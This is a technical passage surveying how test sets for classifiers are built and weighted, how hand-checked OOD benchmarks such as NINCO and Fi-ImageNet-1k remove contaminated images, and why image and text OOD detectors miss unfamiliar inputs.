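A similar correction can recover the pool's accuracy from a set that deliberately contains too many errors, as long as every input had a known chance of selection. An input with a 1% chance represents a hundred inputs in the pool, so it should count a hundred times. With N inputs in the pool, the estimate is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

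where c_i is 1 if the model answers input i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and π_i is the input's chance of selection.

Take a pool of 10,000 inputs. The model is uncertain about 1,000 of them and gets 50% right. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 98% right. Its true accuracy is therefore (500 + 8,820)/10,000, or 93.2%. To find failures, a developer draws 150 inputs at random from the uncertain group and 50 from the confident group:

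| Group | In the pool | Selected | Correct, as expected | Weight of each input | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | 150 | 75 | 6.67 | 500 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 50 | 49 | 180 | 8,820 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 124 | | 9,320 |

Unweighted accuracy on the selected set is 124/200, or 62%, which is 31 points too low. Weighted accuracy is 9,320/10,000, or 93.2%. The set also contains about 76 errors, compared with about 14 in a random sample of 200.

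Because of the weights, one additional error among the 50 confident inputs lowers the estimate by 1.8 points, while one error in a simple random sample of 200 lowers it by 0.5. Here the two designs have almost the same standard error, about 1.8 points, because the developer samples the uncertain group thoroughly. With only ten confident inputs, the standard error would rise to about 4 points.

Missing weights may also explain one of the more surprising results in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. DeepEST, which is designed to estimate accuracy while looking for errors, was off by an average of 22.68 points in the classification settings. The study measures unweighted accuracy on the selected inputs. For one digit classifier, DeepEST's sets averaged 38 errors in 125 inputs, or about 30%, compared with 5% in the pool. That difference nearly matches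 the 25.6-point error in the published table. The result therefore reflects the use of an error-seeking sample without weights, and is little evidence of how well DeepEST could estimate accuracy with them.

Weighting cannot correct a test set that contains only the highest-scoring inputs. The other inputs had no chance of selection, so the set provides no information about the model's accuracy on them. A developer who wants the top-scoring inputs can also label a random sample of the rest. For example, if the model makes 100 errors on the top 150 of 10,000 inputs and one error on a random 50 of the other 9,850, it makes an estimated 100 + 9,850/50 = 297 errors on the whole pool, for an estimated accuracy of about 97%.

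## NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k: checking by hand that images belong to no training class

Researchers test an OOD detector on one group of inputs from the training classes, which it should accept, and a second group from outside them, which it should reject. If a photograph in the second group shows a training class, the test counts a correct acceptance as an error. For classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, researchers usually took the second group from existing collections and relied on class names to rule out overlap. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked at the photographs in eleven test sets and found training objects in all of them. In three of the sets, more than half of the images showed one. They then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) and checked every image in it by hand.

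### How training objects got into eleven OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it shows no object from any ImageNet-1k class, even in the background. They use the term categorical contamination when a whole class in an OOD dataset overlaps with a training class, as hayfields in the scene dataset Places overlap with ImageNet's hay class. Incidental contamination occurs when the class is OOD but a particular photograph also shows a training object. For example, photographs of table knives often include a plate, and the striped surfaces in the Textures dataset include zebras.

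Five of the eleven sets come from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose classes are nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree. Removing every class above or below one of the thousand training classes in the tree still leaves images that belong to a training class. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its photographs show German shepherds, which are a training class.

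To measure contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones, at most 6.7% of a sample. The table gives the share of the remaining images that showed a training object. The last two columns come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight main classifiers, on each full set and on the images that passed inspection. Each entry in these columns is the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors they tried.

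| Set | Contents | Images with a training object (%) | FPR@95, full set (%) | FPR@95, cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Wild plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | General photographs | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet classes | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| 360OpenSet | Other ImageNet classes | 26.9 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
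| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Other ImageNet classes | 32.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| COOD | Other ImageNet classes | 38.2 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| SSB-hard | Other ImageNet classes | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| SSB-easy | Other ImageNet classes | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Places | Scenes | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

Even ImageNet-O, whose makers chose the final photographs by hand, has training objects in a fifth of its images.

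Contamination makes good detectors look bad. Suppose a detector rejects every true outsider in Species and accepts 95% of the images with a training object. Its FPR@95 would be 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%, although it made no mistake on the outsiders. EVA02-L gets a lower figure, 40.2%, because it also rejects many of the contaminated images, in which the training object may be small or partly hidden. Textures allows a rough estimate of how many, since the same detector did best on both versions of that set. If a is the share of contaminated images that EVA02-L accepts, then

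$$0.256\,a + 0.744 \times 0.097 = 0.212, \qquad a \approx 0.55$$

It therefore accepts about 55% of them, compared with 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A weaker classifier that misses more background objects would accept fewer and score better. Bitterwolf and colleagues show this with a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges, which are a training class, and this counted as an error. The older ResNet-50 was scored as correct because it had low confidence in its prediction, even though it classified the bat as a squirrel monkey.

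### How cleaning changed the comparison of detectors

Cleaning lowered EVA02-L's average rate over the eleven sets from 22.6% to 12.2% and changed which sets look difficult. SSB-easy and SSB-hard each contain a thousand classes, chosen by their distance from the training classes in WordNet. EVA02-L's rates on the full sets are only 3 points apart because contamination hides most of the difference between the two sets. On the cleaned samples, the rates are 17 points apart, a gap too large to be explained by the small samples of 151 and 208 images.

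Removing the contaminated images helped the stronger detector, the Mahalanobis distance, more than the softmax score. With a ViT, FPR@95 on the Species sample fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 25.6 points for the softmax score. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points, respectively.

The detectors' rankings also changed. On the older sets, the best detector for one ViT was ViM, which combines the classifier's features with its class scores. On NINCO, the best was the Mahalanobis distance, and a variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, rose from sixth place to second. Cleaning may not explain these changes, because NINCO also has different classes from the older sets. But Bitterwolf and colleagues report that their overall conclusions on the cleaned samples resemble those on NINCO, which makes contamination a more plausible explanation.

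*COSTARR* (2025) has more direct evidence. Its researchers compared their detector with another, PostMax, on Places and looked at the photographs responsible for the difference. All of them visibly overlapped with ImageNet's training data. The researchers had a stake in the comparison, so an independent check would carry more weight. They also excluded every set with more than 20% contamination from their main results, a rule that would leave only two of the eleven sets in the table.

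### Inspecting NINCO image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues first decided whether each candidate class could be OOD, using WordNet's definitions, Wikipedia and the taxonomy on iNaturalist. ImageNet often lists several names for one class, so a candidate had to fall outside all of them. For example, the orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Bornean species. Sumatran orangutans are a different species but still fit the English name, so they can't count as OOD. The northern elephant seal can count as OOD because it lacks the external ears that distinguish sea lions, which are a training class.

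They then looked at every photograph. To help remember the thousand training classes, they displayed the five to which a ViT assigned the highest probabilities. They removed a photograph if an object from any training class was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They also removed photographs that didn't show the intended object, such as iNaturalist pictures of an animal's traces or remains. This left 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. They did the work themselves instead of hiring crowd workers or students, so that they could research doubtful cases and judge similar ones consistently.

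NINCO has about 92 photographs per class, enough to show which classes a detector fails on. The best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, wrongly accepted 27.5% of the photographs in an average class. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they confuse with bagels, but none of the California pitcher plants.

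Real photographs don't cover every kind of unfamiliar input, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. The same ViT with ViM had a fairly low rate of 32.6% on NINCO but accepted every plain white image, which a faulty camera could easily produce.

### Building Fi-ImageNet-1k from ImageNet's own errors

Most of NINCO's photographs come from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector may reject them for their style rather than their content. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a paper on another set with hand-picked classes, reports that many detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for images that belong to no training class among ImageNet's own 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers normally use as the ID group.

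They started from ReImageNet, for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. The annotators assigned 2,597 photographs to no class, marking 474 of them as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". They did not name the objects in these photographs, so Rozumnyi and colleagues had other annotators examine them with five kinds of evidence:

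- a description from the language model GPT-5.4, which had to choose one of the thousand class names or propose a specific name of its own
- the results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the photograph's original page
- the original ImageNet label
- the training classes that a model of images and text ranked closest to the photograph
- the training classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen in place of the original label

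One photograph originally labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. Before accepting it as OOD, the annotators had to compare it with the training classes from the last two sources.

Two annotators independently labeled each photograph OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label it OOD, an annotator had to give the object a specific name and find no object from a training class anywhere in the picture. A third annotator reviewed the photograph with them only if they disagreed, and they marked it ambiguous unless all three agreed.

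| Verdict in ReImageNet | Photographs | Confirmed as OOD | Training object found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The 655 confirmed photographs make up Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### The limits of a single round of review

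If a developer had used the 474 photographs from the first round as an OOD set, at least 41.6% of them would have shown a training object. If we exclude undecided photographs, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did in their survey, the share is 197/402, or 49%, which is higher than in SSB-hard. Yet the first annotators had studied each group of classes beforehand, consulted iNaturalist for similar species, and received regular feedback.

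This is partly because outsiders are rare in ImageNet, as they were in the earlier pool of 10,000 candidates. The 197 photographs are only 0.4% of the 50,000 that the annotators labelled, but they are almost as numerous as the 205 confirmed outsiders. A second round of review is most useful for the items selected in the first round, and it takes little work because there are few of them.

Some of the 197 may not be mistakes. Volkov and colleagues told their annotators to label objects that stand out at first sight, because labels for tiny objects had depended on how hard each annotator looked. Rozumnyi and colleagues ruled a photograph out if a training object was visible anywhere. A photograph with a barely visible car wheel in the background could correctly have no class under the first rule but count as ID under the second. The 41.6% may therefore include both errors and images that only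 the stricter rule excludes, and the published counts don't separate the two.

The second round also left out the other 47,403 photographs, so if the first annotators matched a photograph to a training class when it belonged to none, it is still in the ID group.

Volkov and colleagues similarly argue from their own work that nobody can finish annotation on this scale in one pass, because annotators discover many of the unclear definitions only while labelling. In a group of difficult photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues have begun a second pass over the whole set.

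### Detector results on the confirmed photographs

The table shows the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors for five classifiers.

| Classifier | Fi-ImageNet-1k (%) | NINCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| ViT-B | 69.0 | 24.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8 | 17.0 |
| EVA02-L | 65.0 | 16.9 |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4 | 18.1 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L removes more than two thirds of the errors on NINCO but less than a fifth of those on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Among 30 classifiers, DINOv3-7B with relative Mahalanobis++ had the lowest error rate, 64.4%. Relative Mahalanobis++ is a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance that first scales each feature vector to length one.

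The lowest rate of all was 51.2%. It came from SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images with text, and a detector called NegLabel. NegLabel compares a photograph x with the names of the training classes, t_c, and with a list of outside names, u_m. Written so that a higher score means a less familiar image, it is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_m a(x,u_m)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,u_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(x,t)}{0.01}\right)$$

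The cosine measures how well a name matches the photograph. Because the cosine is divided by 0.01, a name whose cosine is 0.02 higher counts about seven times as much. Suppose the terms for the training classes add up to 6 and the terms for the outside names add up to 2, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. If the developer adds "Denison barb" to the outside names and its term is 12, the score rises to 14/20 = 0.7.

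The detector thus depends on having the right name in its list. With 5,000 WordNet terms chosen for being unlike the training classes, the average FPR@95 over eight models was 74.6%. With about 19,600 names of lookalikes that GPT-5.4 suggested for the training classes, it was 58.6%. With the 522 correct names from Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, the average fell to 13.8%, and SigLIP2-g reached 6.0%. A developer wouldn't have those names in practice, but the result shows that the models can distinguish most of these photographs from the training classes when given suitable names.

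The 51.2% figure probably overstates the detector's performance somewhat. Rozumnyi and colleagues used Fi-ImageNet-1k to choose the length of the name lists, and the figure is the best of many combinations tested on the same photographs, so a detector chosen in advance would probably do worse. GPT-5.4 also helped the annotators name the objects, so the set may favour objects that GPT-5.4 can name, which are more likely to appear in its own list of lookalikes.

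The gap between 65.0% and 16.9% for EVA02-L has several possible causes. Every photograph in Fi-ImageNet-1k had once passed human checks as a member of a training class, so it is likely to resemble that class. The annotators marked 54.7% of the photographs as close relatives of the original class, such as a black-footed cat labeled "lynx". But close relatives don't explain the whole gap. With a basic score for image-text models, FPR@95 averaged 83.1% on the close relatives, 75.6% on the other Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs and 60.9% on NINCO. The Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs come from the same source as the training images, so their style doesn't set them apart, which may account for some of the remaining difference. The training images probably contain similar labeling errors, in which case a classifier may have been trained to label black-footed cats as lynxes.

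Fi-ImageNet-1k is not the hardest set by every measure. EVA02-L's best AUROC is 0.842 on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 0.833 on the full ImageNet-1K-OOD set. However, contamination lowers the ImageNet-1K-OOD score, which is 0.913 on a cleaned sample of that set.

### Costs and biases of the review

Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed 655 photographs and excluded 980 as undecided. The exclusion is reasonable, because a detector's answer can't be checked on a photograph whose correct answer is unknown. But the final set contains only objects that people could identify with confidence, so results on Fi-ImageNet-1k give little indication of how a detector handles the blurred and unidentifiable pictures that a classifier will also receive in use.

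The evidence from models is harder to assess. A second annotator can catch the first one's slip, but a persuasive wrong description can mislead both if they have both read it. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model suggestions may influence their annotators too. An image would remain in NINCO if it contained an object from a training class that neither the reviewer nor the ViT noticed. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report how often their first two annotators disagreed. It would be useful to have new annotators judge a sample without GPT-5.4's description and compare their verdicts with the original ones.

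Moderate errors in the labels would not change the main result. Suppose 10% of the 655 photographs actually show a training object and EVA02-L accepts 95% of those. Its FPR@95 on the true outsiders would be

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.10 \times 0.95}{0.90} \approx 0.62$$

which is still far above its rate on NINCO.

Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 photographs, but that is enough to estimate a 65% rate with a standard error of about 1.9 points. NINCO has nine times as many photographs, but they come from only 64 classes, and the rates for those classes vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 29 points for the ViT with the Mahalanobis distance. If the classes were a random sample of possible outsiders, the standard error of the average would be 29/√64, or about 3.6 points. Fi-ImageNet-1k covers 522 kinds of object, so its average depends less on any one of them. However, it has too few photographs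 of each kind to show which kinds a detector misses, and too few overall to identify the best detector with confidence, since the top two are less than 3 points apart for each of the eight main classifiers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires manual checks, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the problem the set is meant to test. Checking every image is impractical for very large collections, so *ICONIC-444* (2026), which describes a dataset of 3.1 million images, combines manual and automatic checks. In each class, people inspect the images with the most extreme features, and a classifier trained on their verdicts screens the rest. People then review every image the classifier rejects. Contaminated images that look ordinary could still pass.

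## Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs and flag familiar ones

Even the best detectors accept most photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k, although people have checked that none of the photographs shows a training class. Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (ICML 2025) that new formulas won't remove such errors.

Most detectors rely on a classifier trained only to distinguish the training classes. The Mahalanobis distance can show that an input's features are unusual for that classifier, and the softmax score can show that its label is uncertain, but neither shows whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

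### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images from these classes correctly. They then gave it images of dogs. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning what separates cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks, so the softmax score could not separate the dogs from the trucks.

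A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, which include many breeds of dog, has to learn far more than one trained on three classes. Li and colleagues therefore took the features of four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier on each set to separate ID from OOD images. They trained it with true ID and OOD labels, which a real detector would not have, and tested it on other images from the same collections. It still could not separate the two groups cleanly on difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features.

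"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary between the groups, whereas nearest-neighbour distance, for example, can follow a curved one. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that on news stories about new topics, the softmax score, which uses no OOD labels, had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.720 for a linear classifier trained with them. The comparison is uneven, since the linear classifier used only word counts and the softmax score came from a language model, but it shows that a simple classifier with the right labels doesn't set an upper limit on detection.

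The other problem with features is that most are irrelevant to detecting any particular kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data, and the OOD inputs differ only in having a mean of 3 on one feature. Mahalanobis distance on that feature alone has an AUROC of about 0.97. With all 512 features, the squared distance for in-distribution inputs averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The average for OOD inputs is only 9 higher, so AUROC falls to about 0.58.

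Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features vary most. They chose how many directions to keep based on the resulting AUROC. The Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

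A developer needs examples of the OOD data to choose the directions this way, and the best directions for one collection can be bad for another. With the 32 directions that best suited ImageNet-OOD, a vision transformer detected that collection better but did worse on Textures and iNaturalist photographs. Tuning a detector on one kind of OOD data may therefore make it less sensitive to other kinds, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find many kinds of unfamiliar input in a pool.

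### Doubt about the label

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with images from ImageNet-OOD. Confidence-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, because the classifiers were also uncertain about the photographs with several objects. A developer who selects images for low confidence will collect many of these photographs.

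Unfamiliar images can also receive confident labels. Across 14 image models and three OOD collections, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images at the usual 95% threshold. All the confidence-based scores performed close to chance on the "striped" images from Textures. The test set may be partly responsible, since some of those images show zebras, a training class.

Li and colleagues report a similar failure on text. They used BART, a language model, trained to classify sentence pairs from Multi-NLI, which covers many genres. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, four confidence-based scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, so the scores did not separate the two sources. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so high confidence is appropriate when the model classifies a caption pair correctly, and the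 result is a failure only if the aim is to identify the source.

A badly built test can make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigates a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as out-of-distribution, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

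Balachandran says these findings complement those of Li and colleagues, whose argument the corrected tests partly support. In 19 correctly built settings, a classifier with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The gap was small for memos but large for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the classifier reached 0.882 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60. Balachandran's paper is a preprint by a single researcher, so the results need independent confirmation, but they suggest that a developer who sees an AUROC well below 0.5 should check the reference data before blaming the detector.

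### Larger models and training on outsiders

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that their own task doesn't require. Li and colleagues compared twelve models and found that this helps, but slowly. Even with features from the largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained on a very large collection of web images, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best real detector did considerably worse. DINOv2 dates from 2023, but its successor, DINOv3-7B, still accepted 64.4% of Fi-ImageNet-1k with its best detector.

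Some of the improvement in larger models comes from training on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. Several of the best models had trained on it, and their detection scores jumped while their accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned of this problem with ImageNet-O.

Outlier exposure adds examples of outsiders to the training data and teaches the classifier to be uncertain about them. The loss has two parts:

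$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, and u gives every class the same probability (10% for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes). The constant α sets the weight of the second term. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way with α = 0.5. It became better at detecting most datasets with new classes, but not MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because the training outliers were ordinary photographs.

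Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that still belonged to the ten classes but came from other collections or had added noise and blur. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly. A developer who wants to measure a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs therefore has reason to train the detector as a separate model, because using outlier exposure on the tested model would change the behaviour being measured.

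Developers can also give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works only for outsiders similar to the examples the developer included.

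Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure a different kind of uncertainty, which arises when several models fit the limited training data equally well but make different predictions for a new input. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, because fewer models still fit. With unlimited data on cats and trucks, every remaining model could classify a dog as a cat. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of a classifier's last layer and found that detection became worse with more in-distribution data. Their argument is convincing for very large datasets, but differences between models' predictions could still help detect unfamiliar inputs when training data are scarce.

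### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model seems better suited to the task, because it learns how probable each input is under the training distribution. A low probability is still only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

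and a model of the training data supplies only p(x | ID).

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell curves of variance 1, one for the ID data with mean 0 and one for the OOD data with mean 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the ID curve, so a likelihood detector gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the OOD curve as under the ID curve, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. A perfect model of the ID data has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left would score larger values as more unusual and have an AUROC of about 0.92.

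The example shows that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector, but a developer couldn't use this without knowing where the OOD data lie. If the mean of the OOD data were −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the correct model's would stay at 0.86. The correct model is therefore the safer choice when nothing is known about the OOD data.

Likelihood can also depend on details that don't matter for the test. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A model that learns these frequencies will rate every dog as 100 times less probable than every cat, although both are equally ID. A developer looking for other animals would need a model that ignores breeds, but would need one that distinguishes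 them when looking for new breeds.

Li and colleagues observed similar problems in trained models. They scored ImageNet features with a model that fits one Gaussian to each class, then replaced its covariance matrix step by step with one that treats all directions alike. At each step, the model fitted the training data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on Textures. When they added noise to texture images, the generator often restored them accurately, even though it had never trained on Textures.

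Repetition causes a similar failure in text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports a test that added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each Multi-NLI pair. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.196 at detecting the altered pairs. Each repetition is easy to predict from the previous one, so the altered pairs looked more ordinary than the originals. On pairs with antonyms, where the second sentence repeats most of the first, the AUROC was 0.045. A linear classifier given OOD labels and word counts scored 1.000 and 0.973 on the same two sets.

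A developer who ranks a pool by perplexity would therefore place repetitive text near the bottom, where no reviewer would look. Reversing the ranking would bring these texts to the top, but reviewers would then miss the improbable ones. A separate check for repetition would work better, but a developer would know to add it only after someone had identified the problem.

### Changes of source and new topics in text

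Detectors have also produced nearly perfect results. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, without further training. It took 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic, as reference data and measured how far the features of other texts lay from those of the posts. With the Mahalanobis distance, the FPR@95 was 0.0% on six of seven other collections and 1.2% on the seventh, the IMDb film reviews.

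Training RoBERTa further on the newsgroup topics made detection worse. On the sentence pairs in RTE, the best of three training methods had an error rate of 24.8%, compared with 0.0% for the original model. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the original model groups texts by source, so the newsgroup posts form their own cluster. Further training splits this cluster by topic, and texts from other sources end up between the new clusters.

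This is the strongest evidence against dismissing OOD detectors in general, but it doesn't contradict the argument about classifiers. RoBERTa had learned to predict missing words in a very large body of text, and features of style and format help with that task even though a topic classifier doesn't need them. The test was also easy because newsgroup posts differ greatly from single sentences and sentence pairs. A developer usually knows which collection an item comes from without a detector.

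Detection was much worse when the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news stories by topic, using some topics as reference data and the others as unfamiliar inputs. With the original RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 93.9%, close to the 95% expected from guessing, and the nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR@95 of 84.5%. Further training on the known topics lowered both rates to about 47%.

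*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off across a wider range of data. The study used four pairs of datasets that differ in source or style, such as tweets and Wikipedia comments, and four pairs with new classes, such as unfamiliar requests to a dialogue system. The table shows the average FPR@95 for each group.

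| Detector | New source or style (%) | New classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.9 | 56.9 |
| Perplexity | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis, original RoBERTa | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis, further trained | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, original RoBERTa | 28.7 | 63.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, further trained | 81.0 | 32.8 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 |

None of the existing detectors handled both kinds of change well. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* had similarly found that perplexity did better than the softmax score on 11 of 12 pairs with a change of source, but worse on both pairs with new classes.

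To find out why further training hurts detection, Chen and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa's features could still be used to tell how long a text was and whether two of its words had been swapped. As training continued, the model improved at its own task, but its features held less information about length and word order, and it became worse at detecting texts from another source. Training methods that preserve more of the original features reduced the damage, which supports the explanation that losing this kind of information hurts detection. The most effective method lowered the rate for a new source or style from 81.0% to 60.3%, still about twice the original model's rate.

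GNOME, their own score, averages the Mahalanobis distances from the original and the further-trained model. Because the two distances have different scales, Chen and colleagues first subtract the mean μ for ID texts and divide by the standard deviation σ:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_{\text{orig}}(x)-\mu_{\text{orig}}}{\sigma_{\text{orig}}} + \frac{M_{\text{trained}}(x)-\mu_{\text{trained}}}{\sigma_{\text{trained}}}\right)$$

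Suppose ID texts have a mean distance of 800 and a standard deviation of 100 in the original model, and a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 in the trained model. A text with a distance of 1,100 in the original model and 40 in the trained model is three standard deviations above the first mean and equal to the second, so its score is 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. An average of the raw distances would depend almost entirely on the original model.

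GNOME is the most balanced detector in the table, but it still accepts more than a third of the outsiders in each group. Its rate also varies greatly within the groups, and was 0.04% on one pair of film-review collections and 85.9% on one of the pairs with tweets and Wikipedia comments. The models are small and several years old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since the rate for a new source or style was 58.7% with the larger version of RoBERTa and 29.9% with the smaller one.

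A developer building a test set from text can score the pool separately with each kind of feature and take candidates from the top of both rankings. Reviewers would have more items to check, but a text that ranks near the top on only one kind of feature would reach them even if its average score were not high.

### Predicting the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, question the aim itself. They study runtime monitors, which reject unsafe predictions while a system such as a self-driving car is in use. Such a monitor should catch the model's errors, whatever the source of the input. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it handles correctly:

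$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, even if it comes from the training distribution.

Detecting OOD images can differ greatly from detecting images that a network mislabels. In one example, a network labelled 93.7% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 brightened ones, and all the brightened images count as OOD. A perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened image, including 804 that the network labels correctly, and accept every ordinary image, including 63 that it mislabels.

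Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) sets with two networks. They conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that OOD tests don't show which detector is best at catching the network's errors. They also found that detectors worked better when the reference data excluded training items that the network misclassified. People building test sets can easily do the same, but excluding these items may make more of the difficult in-distribution inputs look unfamiliar.

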